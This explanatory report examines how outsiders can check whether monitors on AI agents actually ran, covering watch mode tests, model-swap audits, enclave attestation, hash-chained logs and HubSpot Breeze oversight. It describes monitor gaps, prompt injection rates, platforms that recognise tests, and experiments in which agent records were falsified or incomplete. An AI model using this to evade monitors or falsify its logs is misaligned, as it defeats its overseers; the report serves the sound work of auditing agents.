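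A monitor also doesn't have to slow the agent down. OpenAI's software kit for building agents runs checks on the user's input alongside the model by default. This minimizes delay, but the agent may already have used a tool by the time a check fails. A monitor that reads stored traces overnight causes no delay during the run.

A tester can learn more from agents that run on the user's own computer. The tester can record their network connections, as AgentSpy does, and may find that the software sends a copy of every step to the company. But this doesn't show whether anyone examines the copies. A later reaction from the company, such as suspending an account a week after a suspicious run, would be good evidence that it checks for abuse, but few testers want to lose their accounts to get it.

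Delays and other traces can therefore give an outsider reason to suspect that a silent monitor exists, but they rarely show that it was running on a given day and can't rule that out.

### What to conclude when nothing happens

Suppose a running monitor visibly reacts to a staged test with probability *q*, and nothing else causes the same reaction. Each test without a reaction multiplies the odds that the monitor is running by 1 − *q*. After *n* such tests, the odds have changed by a factor of (1 − *q*)ⁿ:

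| Chance of a visible reaction (*q*) | 1 silent test | 3 silent tests | 10 silent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.0005 | 0.00000000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 0 (the monitor only records) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value 0.92 is Operator's recall for confirmations, used here as a stand-in because OpenAI published no such figure for watch mode. A tester who starts out 80% sure that the monitor is running has odds of 4 to 1. Three silent tests with *q* = 0.92 would lower the odds to about 0.002 to 1, a probability of 0.2%. If the monitor only records, the tester would still be 80% sure after a thousand tests.

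The formula assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the monitor doesn't cover the website the tester picked. If it doesn't, it will stay silent in every test there, so three silent tests on that website multiply the odds by about 0.2 instead of 0.0005. Testing three websites once each is better than testing one website three times.

The agent's own behavior also affects *q*. If a monitor reacts only when the agent falls for a prompt injection, an agent that resists attacks better makes the monitor harder for an outsider to test. Operator fell for injections in 23% of OpenAI's test scenarios. If such a monitor caught 99% of those cases, its *q* would be about 0.23, and three silent tests would only about halve the odds (a factor of 0.46).

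### What to conclude from a pause

A pause is stronger evidence than the lack of one, but agents also stop for reasons unrelated to the monitor. ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, stops for sign-ins and confirmations, and OpenAI warns that some websites block it. False alarms also cause pauses. Operator's prompt injection monitor had a false alarm rate of 0.34% per screen. If false alarms were independent, a run with 50 harmless screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one needless pause.

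A pause multiplies the odds that the monitor is running by the ratio of two probabilities, that of a pause with the monitor and that of a pause without it. If these are 92% and 15%, the odds rise about sixfold, so a tester who thought there was a 50% chance that the monitor was running would now put it at 86%.

A comparison can give much stronger evidence. To test watch mode, the tester could run the same task ten times, staying on the page in five runs and leaving it in the other five, in random order. Suppose the agent paused in all five runs where the tester left and in none of the others. If leaving made no difference, the chance of the pauses matching the tester's absences this exactly would be 1 in 252. The tester could then be fairly confident that leaving the page caused the pauses.

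But this would show only that the software detected that the user was away, not that a person or machine was checking the shoes in the basket.

### Testing watch mode

Watch mode was unusually easy to test because an account holder could trigger it without doing any harm. They only had to start a task on a sensitive website and leave the page.

Shortly after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, the software developer Simon Willison tested one of the company's claims about it. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had just written that the agent would pause on sensitive sites if the user moved away from the tab. Willison tried this on GitHub, a website where programmers store code, and on an online banking site. In both cases the agent kept going after he switched to another application (Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*).

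In the same week, a journalist asked Atlas to collect contact details from his Gmail account. Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI’s “Agent Mode” surf the web for us* reports that a prominent warning appeared: "Sensitive: ChatGPT will only work while you view the tab." This wording is better evidence than an unexplained pause because it identifies the feature. It shows that watch mode was enabled for that account and covered Gmail, but it doesn't prove that the agent would have stopped if he had left the tab.

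Willison's result is harder to interpret. OpenAI promised a pause only on specific sensitive sites, and perhaps neither website, including his bank's, was on its list. The feature might not have reached his account yet, or it might have been broken. The tab might also have still counted as active, because a tab can remain the active one in its browser window when someone switches to another application. Opening a second tab in Atlas would have been a closer test of what Stuckey described.

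An outsider would learn little about other accounts, even from a well-designed test. OpenAI says access to the cloud browser can vary during a rollout and may depend on a workspace's permissions. The outsider might therefore test a version that a company's employees don't have.

Test results can also go out of date quickly. During testing of Operator, OpenAI raised the recall of its prompt injection monitor from 79% to 99% in one day. A company can weaken or remove a monitor just as fast, and an outsider who tested it the day before wouldn't know.

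It may not be obvious which product someone has tested. *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (Willison, 2026) explains that the name ChatGPT Work covers two products, one that runs in the cloud and one that works with files and programs on the user's computer. Willison had to experiment extensively to work out what the cloud version could do. A test of one version wouldn't show how OpenAI monitors the other.

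Nobody can repeat Willison's test now that Atlas has shut down. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, OpenAI later brought its computer-use features to an extension for Chrome. Leaving the page during a cloud browser task would also prove nothing, because OpenAI designed that agent to continue without the user.

### Why outsiders can't draw a random sample

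A fairly small sample could show whether a company monitors nearly all of its agents' runs. Suppose an auditor picks 300 runs at random, checks each one and finds that monitoring ran in all of them. If a share *p* of the company's runs were unmonitored, the chance of picking none of those would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the auditor could say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the company's runs are unmonitored.

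A random sample of 300 runs is enough whether a company has ten thousand runs or ten billion. But 1% of a million runs is still 10,000 runs, and they could be the ones that matter most. If fewer than 1% of runs include a payment, every payment could be unmonitored and the sample might easily miss it. A careful auditor would therefore take a separate sample of runs with critical steps.

Outsiders can't do any of this. They have no list of runs to choose from, and even with one, they couldn't see whether a silent monitor had been active in a given run. If they asked the company for 300 examples, they would have to trust it to choose them at random. They have even less access to runs inside other businesses.

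A tester who started 300 runs of their own would learn a lot about one account, but a thousand more runs wouldn't make the sample representative of other people's accounts.

Website owners can observe more than most outsiders because many users' agents visit their sites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says that the cloud browser signs its requests, as ChatGPT Agent did. A shoe shop could therefore identify these visits and measure how long each agent waits before it pays. But an agent might wait two minutes because it stopped for approval, because a monitor flagged something or because the website was slow. The shop also sees only what happens on its own pages.

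### Volkswagen and the problem of recognisable tests

Even many tests can mislead if the product behaves differently when someone tests it. The best-known example is Volkswagen, which sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could recognise an official emissions test. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency said the software's inputs included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure. The emissions controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

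Researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in ordinary cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They found excess emissions that laboratory tests had missed for years. In their 2014 results, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the US limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35. The researchers found this without access to Volkswagen's software.

An agent platform could do something similar by monitoring more strictly when an account looks like a tester's. It might recognise a well-known researcher's name, a standard set of test prompts or a mock shop that went online the day before. No agent company is known to have done this, but a staged test can't rule it out.

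One remedy is to copy the road test by using ordinary accounts for ordinary tasks without telling the company, but this works less well for monitors than for cars. A car emits exhaust wherever it goes, so the researchers could measure it without doing anything unusual. A monitor that intervenes reacts only to trouble, so a tester has to create some, which makes the test easier to recognise. If the monitor only records, the tester has no reaction to measure.

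### Detecting a swapped model

Researchers have made more progress on the related problem of how customers can tell whether an AI provider is secretly using a cheaper model than the one they pay for. As with monitoring, the company makes a claim about software on its own computers, and the customer sees only the output.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to detect such a swap. Swaps involving quantized models, which store the same model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computing time, were the hardest to detect. Programs trained to tell a quantized model's text from the original's were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. Earlier research had reached about 98% accuracy when the texts came from entirely different models.

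Standard benchmarks didn't help much either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge, and a quantized version scored 77.8%. Asking a model what it is can reveal its family but not whether someone has quantized it, and a hidden instruction can make it give another model's name.

Providers can also make detection harder by swapping the model for only some requests. One statistical test compares a batch of the provider's replies with a batch from the genuine model. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the provider's replies came from a quantized model, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

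They also describe benchmark evasion, the equivalent of Volkswagen's software. The provider recognises questions from a known test and sends them to the genuine model, while all other questions go to the cheaper one. This would defeat any audit that uses a fixed set of familiar questions.

Log probabilities, which show the likelihood the model assigned to each word, give a much clearer signal. But many providers offer only a few or none, and the customer needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison. The values also vary slightly with hardware and software.

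*API-TAIL* (2026) introduces a more sensitive test that needs only the text of the replies, along with the auditor's own copy of the advertised model. The auditor uses the copy to calculate how surprising each reply is:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²

*s* is the surprise at each token (a word or part of a word), *H* is the surprise expected at that point under the advertised model, and σ² is the expected variance. A typical reply from that model has a *z* near 0. The auditor counts the replies with a *z* above 3, since these may come from another model.

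Honest providers run the same model with different settings, which can make all of its replies somewhat more or less surprising. So the test adjusts for any shift across the whole batch, then flags a provider only if there are more outliers than legitimate settings would produce.

With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the test detected a swap of 10% of replies at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 services that appeared honest. In one combination, however, its detection rate was 0%, even with 400 requests. The substitute there was the previous version of the advertised model, running on its developer's own platform. When another company served the same substitute, the test caught it 69% of the time. An outsider relying on the test could not tell which of these situations they were in.

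Such audits can still expose problems. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed an identity check and another three differed substantially from the official versions. What the services sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official model.

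Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the services during the audit because doing so might have changed how the services behaved. They also warn that a failed check is evidence of a model swap but not proof, and that a service that passes may use a different model later.

Monitoring is harder to verify than a model's identity. A substituted model writes every reply, so it may leave signs in any of them, and an auditor can combine weak signs from hundreds of ordinary requests. A monitor that never intervenes leaves no such signs because it contributes nothing to the replies. Even for substituted models, Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to customers reliably catches a determined provider. They see more promise in attestation, in which the provider's hardware signs a statement of which program it ran.

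## Cryptographic proof that a monitor ran

With attestation, a company can prove which program ran on its computers without letting anyone inspect the computers. If that program included a monitor, a user or a shop could check that the monitor was running during a particular purchase, which staged tests often can't show.

### Hashes, signatures and enclaves

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file or message. The same input always produces the same hash, but changing even one character produces a completely different hash. In practice, nobody can find two inputs that share a hash. If a shop publishes the hash of an order for one pair of shoes, it can't later pass off an order for two pairs as the original, because the hashes wouldn't match.

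A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer. The hardware isolates the program inside and encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read or change the program while it runs. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of ways to identify agents, lists Intel's SGX and TDX and ARM's TrustZone as examples.

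An attestation combines all of these. When a program starts in an enclave, the hardware calculates the program's hash, called a measurement. The hardware or cloud platform then signs a statement containing the measurement. A customer elsewhere can calculate the hash of the program they expect and compare it with the measurement. The program can also add its own data to the statement, such as the hash of a reply it has just produced.

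A matching hash is useful only if the customer knows what the program does. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, a company with secret code can prove that the code ran unmodified, but not that it has any particular safety property. The survey describes a possible solution, in which a language model inspects the secret code inside an enclave and attaches its assessment to the code's hash. Customers would then have to trust that model's judgement, and publishing the monitor's code is simpler.

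### Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) apply attestation to guardrails, which are automated monitors that check an agent's inputs, tool calls or replies and can block them. A developer might advertise a guardrail and then skip it or run a weaker version, and users would see only the replies. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their agents secret. The design therefore makes the guardrail public and leaves the agent private:

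1. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a wrapper, a program that the agent's inputs, tool calls and replies must pass through. The wrapper's code is also public.
2. The developer starts the wrapper in an enclave, which records its measurement, *m*.
3. The developer loads the private agent. It isn't part of the measurement, so nobody needs to see it to check *m*.
4. A user sends a request, *x*, and the agent produces a reply, *r*, under the guardrail's supervision.
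5. The wrapper calculates *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and obtains a signed attestation that contains both *m* and *d*.
6. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the hash of the public wrapper, and compares *d* with the hash of the request and reply.

If everything matches, the user knows that this wrapper, with this guardrail, handled this request and produced this reply. Weakening the guardrail changes *m*, and editing the reply afterwards changes *d*, so a developer would have to forge the platform's signature to hide either change.

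Jin and colleagues built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the reply in another 100. Verification caught all 210 changes. In theory, the cryptography should catch every such change, so the result mainly shows that they implemented the checks correctly. They didn't try to break into the enclave.

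Replies took 25% longer to generate on one set of questions and 38% longer on another, and the guardrails' checks took 28% to 30% longer. These figures are rough because response times varied widely. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, or about $140 a month instead of $8. Neither price includes the agent's language model, which ran elsewhere.

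The user has to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing key. In these experiments, the user also had to trust other companies. The wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3, the model behind one of the guardrails, through an outside service. The attestation proves that the wrapper was programmed to consult that service, but not which model answered, so it would have remained valid even if the service had secretly swapped in a cheaper model.

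The researchers also deployed the agent as a chatbot on Telegram, where users could ask for an attestation during the conversation. This version's attestations covered the reply but not the request, so a valid attestation for "Yes, that's safe" wouldn't show what the user had asked about.

A complete attestation proves that the guardrail ran, but a user could still receive a harmful reply that the guardrail missed. In the researchers' test, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe content, and 59% of its warnings were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.56 out of 1. Jin and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer can study a public guardrail and look for ways around it. The wrapper might also have a flaw that lets the private agent bypass it from inside the enclave, so they suggest letting developers add only text, such as prompts, after the measurement.

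Proof-of-Guardrail is strong evidence that a monitor ran but much weaker evidence that it would have caught a problem. It also proves less about a long run than about a single reply. In the public code, the wrapper checks tool calls, but the attestation commits only to the request and the final reply. A user who wanted to know which shops the agent had visited would also need a record of its steps.

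### Other kinds of proof

Several other methods can prove something about an agent or its model. They differ in what they prove and whom an outsider has to trust.

| Method | What it proves | Whom an outsider must trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A known guardrail ran when the agent produced this reply | The cloud platform and any outside service the guardrail uses | Replies 25–38% slower |
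| Attestable audit | The model that replied is the one that earned a certain test score | The maker of the secure hardware | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary GPU |
| Proof of Execution | The recorded steps stayed within the agent's permissions | Whoever controls the approvals and the record | About 2.7 milliseconds per run |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed the entries since a certain point | Whoever writes the entries, and whoever keeps a copy of the latest hash | Less than a millisecond per entry, as a design goal |
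| Zero-knowledge proof | A specified calculation gave this result | Nobody's hardware, but someone has to specify the right calculation | Orders of magnitude slower than enclaves |

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how an auditor can test a developer's model before a run starts, without receiving the model or revealing the test questions to the developer. Both parties send their material, encrypted, to an enclave, which runs the tests and publishes the score with the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Later, a second enclave loads the model, checks that its hash matches the published one and attaches a signed statement to each reply, linking the reply to the score.

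This would detect model swaps that customers struggle to notice from text alone, but it wouldn't show that anything monitored the replies. The two designs could complement each other. An auditor could test a guardrail in an enclave and publish its score, and each later attestation could refer to that score. The user would then learn both that the guardrail had run and how often it had missed problems in the test.

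The high cost in the table comes mostly from the prototype's use of ordinary processors. Running on the same kind of processor without an enclave still cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens, so the enclave roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) focuses on the individual steps of a run. Its design, developed at the company AlphaBitCore, assigns four jobs to separate components. A planner proposes an action, and a gateway approves or refuses it under a contract that lists what the agent may do. A third component, the only one with the necessary credentials, carries out the approved action. A recorder signs each event and links it to the one before. The system issues a certificate only if every executed action had prior approval and stayed within its limits,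 refused actions had no effect, and the record is intact and contains what is needed to replay the run.

For example, an agent with permission to look up share prices might try to place an order with a broker. The gateway would refuse, and the refusal would go into the record. If the record then showed a trade resulting from the refused request, the run would get no certificate.

The prototype rejected every manipulated record in two sets of 10,000 trials. It ran on a single machine, and, as Rhodes and Kang point out, the attacks failed by design because they broke a link or lacked an approval. They also prove a limit on how often the system could certify a run that broke the rules:

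*P*(false certificate) ≤ *ε*(cryptography) + *ε*(missing steps) + *ε*(undeclared inputs) + *ε*(clock)

The first term is the chance that someone breaks the cryptography, which is negligible. The others depend on how well the company runs its systems. If an action goes unrecorded in 1% of runs, the guarantee can't put the chance of failure below 1%, however strong the signatures are. And if the contract permits a harmful action, the agent can take it and still receive a valid certificate.

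A tamper-evident log is a simpler way to protect a record. Each entry includes a hash of the entry and of everything before it:

*h*ᵢ = Hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here, *e*ᵢ is the new entry and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. If someone changes the shoe size in entry 12, its hash changes and no longer matches the previous hash used for entry 13. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small program that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch.

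However, someone who controls the whole log can change entry 12 and recalculate every hash after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) explains that an outsider can detect this only by comparing the log with a hash that the company deposited elsewhere before the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the log stays within the operator's systems. One deposited hash protects every earlier entry, so the company needs to send only the latest hash, for example to a public timestamping service every hour.

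A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data they used. It doesn't need an enclave, so nobody has to trust an enclave's manufacturer. But such a proof establishes only the statement it encodes, as *SoK* (2026), a review of systems for trade between agents, points out. A proof that a guardrail approved some text doesn't show that the agent sent that text to the user, unless the statement covers both. The method is also too slow to use when a large model checks every step, though it may suit simple rules such as "the total was below $120".

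### Use in commercial agents

There is little public evidence that commercial agents use these methods to prove that monitoring ran. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks, including the coding agents Cline and aider. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept append-only logs, one of them with a checksum, but the agent's own software wrote both the logs and the checksum.

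A language model made these judgements by reading the source code and had to quote the relevant lines. A model from a second company also found no framework that met the standard, and it agreed with the first on 15 of the 16 verdicts. Because the audit relied on source code, it can't show what closed platforms such as ChatGPT Work do on their own servers.

Dai and colleagues cite a related product, Dapr, which is software for running applications across several computers. In June 2026, Dapr added tamper detection for workflow histories, but the feature is off by default. Proof-of-Guardrail's developers have run it on a real messaging service, but only as a demonstration.

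### Signed web requests

Two other kinds of signature, already used in agent products or payment systems, are easy to mistake for evidence of monitoring. One is the signature that ChatGPT attaches to its web requests under the RFC 9421 standard.

Willison captured a signed request from ChatGPT agent in August 2025. The signature covered the website's name, the type of request, the path of the page, a field identifying ChatGPT as the sender, the time, an expiry one hour later and a random value. It contained nothing about whether a user was present or a monitor was running. It also didn't cover the contents of forms, so someone could change the shoe size in an order without invalidating the signature.

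This is enough to stop other software from impersonating ChatGPT, which is its purpose. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, proposes that each provider use its own key to sign every request its bots make. Websites can then recognise the service and decide whether to let it in.

A website also can't learn from the signature which safeguards the product has. ChatGPT agent had watch mode, while its successor was designed to work without the user. Yet OpenAI gives the same sender address for the newer cloud browser, and some security services still list it as ChatGPT Agent. A shop that took this name as a sign of supervision would be relying on watch mode, which probably no longer exists.

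### Signed approvals

Payment systems come closer to proving that a person took part. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to show merchants and payment companies what a user has authorised an agent to buy. It uses signed documents called mandates. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, a purchase with the user present works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the final order.
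2. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen, displays the order to the user. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this screen to run on ordinary code without a language model, so the agent can't approve its own order.
3. The user approves the purchase, for example with a fingerprint.
4. The trusted surface signs one mandate for the order and another for the payment. Both contain the hash of the shop's order.
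5. The payment companies and the shop check the mandates before completing the sale.

If the agent later changed the size or added a second pair, the hash would no longer match. A matching hash is good evidence that someone approved a particular order, provided the signature came from the user.

That depends on whose key signed the mandates. AP2 allows either the user's credential or, if the shop or payment company trusts the agent's provider, the provider's key. The provider's signature proves only that the provider vouches for the user's approval. The provider can also supply the confirmation screen, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. A dishonest or faulty provider could then sign an order that no user had seen, and the shop couldn't tell.

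*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the same problem with an invented case. A company claims that "a person approves every external email". Its agent emails a document to a press address, and the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm". But the company's rule requires a separate authorisation server to record each approval, including the recipient and the attachment's hash, and the server recorded none for this email. If the server's log is complete, the email disproves the company's claim. The click doesn't count, because only the agent's side recorded it.

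AP2 also covers purchases made while the user is absent. Its documentation gives the example of buying shoes when the price drops below $100. The user signs the conditions in advance, and the agent signs the final order with its own key. A shop can therefore tell whether the user approved the exact order or only the conditions. If the conditions are unclear, the shop can require the user to return to confirm.

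Neither kind of mandate shows that anyone watched the agent while it shopped. The order mandate's timestamp is optional, so it may not even record the time of approval, though the shop's receipt must include a timestamp.

Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. According to Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, a companion system from Mastercard and Google called Verifiable Intent links each user to a cryptographic key, often through the user's own device. Wide use of such keys would make it harder for a provider to invent a user's approval. But in July 2026, the website-analysis company Lumar found only pilots and no verified deployment by a third party.

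### What an attested watch mode would have to prove

An attestation could in principle show that watch mode had worked during a particular run. It would have to cover six things, since leaving out any of them would allow a false claim:

| What it covers | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The run | The company reuses proof from a supervised purchase for an unsupervised one |
| Each step | The record skips the payment |
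| The display code | The user sees a blank or outdated page while the agent works |
| The activity signal | Nothing shows that anyone was using the page |
| The pause rule | The software notices that the user has left but lets the agent continue |
| The time | A click at breakfast counts as supervision of a payment at midnight |

The display code and the pause rule are programs, so the enclave's measurement can cover the parts that run inside it. The measurement would also have to cover the list of sensitive websites, because a working watch mode with an empty list would never pause. If OpenAI had published such a list and attested its use, Willison could have found out whether Atlas had failed to respond to his absence or his bank was not on the list.

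The other items change during the run, so the enclave would have to record them as they happened. A hash chain could link them:

*h*ᵢ = Hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, run, *i*, action, screen, last activity, time)

At the end, or before a payment, the enclave would sign the latest hash together with its measurement. The outsider would then need the underlying entries, or at least those for the sensitive steps. For each one, they could check that:

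time of step − time of last activity ≤ *T*

*T* is the longest allowed period of inactivity. With a limit of 30 seconds, a payment at 14:03:20 would pass if the user had last moved the mouse at 14:03:05, but not if they had last moved it at 14:01:00. At Proof-of-Guardrail's speed, signing every step separately would add about five seconds to a 50-step run, so signing only before critical steps would be more practical.

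Researchers have proposed parts of such a system. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a platform that gives every tool call a token linking it to the attested agent, its input and the decision to allow it. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a design for attesting whether the observed actions of agents on supercomputers stayed within limits derived from their authorised job. Watch mode would also need evidence about the user.

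That evidence is the hardest to get, because the user's screen and mouse are outside the enclave. The enclave can prove that it sent an image to the user's device, but not that the device displayed it. A simple program can imitate mouse movements, and a company that controls the app could generate them. A fingerprint check would be much more convincing, especially if the user's phone signed a fresh random number from the enclave so that nobody could reuse an old response. But few people would tolerate a fingerprint request every 30 seconds, and a product that requested one only before payments would have an approval gate instead of watch mode.

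Even perfect evidence of activity wouldn't prove attention. Someone could touch the sensor whenever the phone buzzed without ever looking at the shoes.

### Runs that leave no proof

Valid attestations also don't show whether there were other runs without them. Suppose a running club claims that it monitored every purchase by its agent, and presents 500 valid attestations. If the agent actually made 5,000 purchases, cryptography could protect the 500 records the club supplied, but it couldn't reveal that the club never made records of the other 4,500.

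*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for a tamper-evident log, lists completeness as something it explicitly doesn't aim for. Zhao proves that no such log can establish it alone. Applied to the email example, the argument is:

1. In one possible history, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both.
2. In another, it sends the same two emails and a third that nobody approved, and leaves the third out of the log.
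3. The log is identical in both histories, including its hashes and signatures.
4. An auditor who sees only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "Every email had approval" would be wrong in the second history, and "an email lacked approval" would be wrong in the first.
5. The auditor therefore can't decide whether the claim is true.

The argument assumes that the company can omit actions from its own log. If every email must pass through a gateway the company doesn't control, the auditor can look for omissions by comparing the gateway's list with the agent's log. In another of Zhao's examples, a valid signed log lists three emails, but the gateway's list has four. The mismatch doesn't prove that the agent broke the rule, because a person might have sent the fourth email from the same account, but the auditor knows what to investigate.

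Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison. In 28 runs, they made aider falsify its own record by either omitting a reply from the model or adding a sentence the model never wrote. The record's hash chain passed verification every time, but comparing the record with a separate log kept outside the agent's software revealed all 28 falsifications. In a harder test with rules fixed in advance, the same comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

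Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, another coding agent, had omitted some of the model's tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs. When the model made several calls at once or used an invalid argument, the software rejected the response and saved neither the response nor the rejection, leaving a record that looked orderly.

The outside log worked because the researchers had blocked every network connection except the one through their logging software, so the agent couldn't avoid it. They then compared the log of 708 model calls with the model provider's copies, and every one matched. An outsider could use the provider's copies in a similar way, if the provider and the customer allowed it. But those copies would cover only calls the outsider knew to ask for, and a company could run other agents through another account or provider.

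Businesses that an agent deals with can help find these missing runs. If the shop has 520 orders from the running club and the club has 500 attestations, 20 orders need an explanation. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts attested by the recipient of an agent's action, which would give an auditor evidence written by someone other than the agent's operator.

The shop could go further and refuse any agent's order that came without proof of monitoring. Every agent purchase there would then have proof, unless the agent passed as a human customer. AP2 already has a similar rule for approvals, which requires a shop to receive a valid mandate before it completes a sale. Requiring proof of monitoring wouldn't stop an agent from leaking private data to an attacker's website, because the attacker has no reason to ask for proof. It would also do little for work inside a company, where an agent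 may change thousands of customer records without sending anything to an outsider who could count the changes.

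## Why enterprise platforms are hard to audit from outside

Businesses use enterprise platforms to build agents and connect them to customer records, email and other internal software. For many of these agents, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether anyone could monitor individual runs.

The Index reports no public information for 69 of the 104 safety fields (66%) across the 13 enterprise platforms, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. The eight safety fields for each agent cover matters such as guardrails, safety tests and known incidents. The Index records the monitoring of runs in a separate category, so the 66% shows how little these companies publish about safety in general, not about monitoring in particular.

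The monitoring field in an AI Agent Index entry can be brief. In the *Copilot Agents* entry, which covers agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the field contains only "Unclear if the reasoning is enabled in models that power the agents". A reader can't tell from this whether a customer can see the agent's tool calls.

Staufer and colleagues also list six platforms whose agents can start in response to an event, such as an incoming email, and finish without human involvement: Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit. The list is probably incomplete, since it omits HubSpot Breeze even though the paper's own case study describes Breeze agents that work the same way.

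### A refund decision in HubSpot Breeze

HubSpot sells software for managing sales, marketing and customer service, and Breeze is its range of AI features. Suppose the shop that sold the running shoes uses Breeze to handle complaints. According to HubSpot's *Create and customize agents in the agent builder* and HubSpot's *Run agents using workflows*, it could set this up as follows:

1. An employee writes the agent's instructions and chooses which data it can use and which actions it can take.
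2. The employee tests the agent and adds it to a workflow, a series of automatic steps that begins whenever a complaint arrives.
3. The agent reads the complaint and the customer's history, and returns "refund", "replacement" or "no refund".
4. The workflow uses this answer to choose the next step, such as sending the customer a rejection.

A custom agent can only read the shop's records unless someone turns on its ability to change them. Read-only access is enough for the agent in this example, because it only returns an answer and the workflow sends the rejection. An approval gate on the agent's own actions might therefore miss the rejection, which is the step that matters to the customer.

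The shop's employees can look at the run in HubSpot's agent inbox. According to HubSpot's *Run agents and review output*, the inbox shows each run's status, such as "Running" or "Needs approval", and what triggered it. An employee can open a run to read the agent's reasoning steps and the sources it used.

HubSpot's inbox for Breeze agents falls short of a real-time monitoring mode. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent, and HubSpot's instructions for the inbox still don't describe one. When a run needs no approval, the inbox is mostly a saved record of what the agent did.

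The inbox can also show which runs nobody has viewed yet. This is unusually direct evidence of whether someone looked at a run, but an employee can mark all output as read without opening it. Even an employee who does open it may do so after the customer has received the rejection.

Suppose the customer wants to know whether anyone was monitoring the agent that rejected the complaint. The customer can learn from HubSpot's public instructions that the shop had access to a list of runs, but not how the shop set up this agent or whether any employee opened this run.

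### Why the customer can't find out

The shop decides how much oversight each agent gets. According to Staufer and colleagues, Breeze requires approval for actions by default when someone creates an agent, but agents in background workflows can run without approval. The shop could require approval for an agent that edits prices and none for one that sorts complaints. A researcher who opened a HubSpot account would see the default settings but not the shop's choices. Other platforms leave similar choices to their customers. Seven of the 13 platforms in the Index describe guardrails that customers can set up, but no sandboxing.

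There may also be nobody who watched the run and can describe it to an auditor. HubSpot limits the workflow step that starts an agent to 500 runs a day. If the shop reached that limit, an employee would need more than eight hours a day to spend one minute checking each run. A person's name in the record doesn't prove they were present, because an automated run uses the permissions of the agent's owner even when the owner is away.

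If a record exists, it is stored in the shop's account. HubSpot lets users share a run with colleagues in the same account or export it as a PDF. The shop could send the customer the PDF, but it would choose which runs to export, and the customer could not independently check that the PDF was complete.

The customer could ask HubSpot, which stores the data, but a platform generally handles such data on behalf of the business that collected it, under a contract that limits what the platform can disclose. The record may also contain personal information about other people, such as an employee's notes or another customer's email. A researcher who wanted one run from each of 300 shops would face this problem with every shop.

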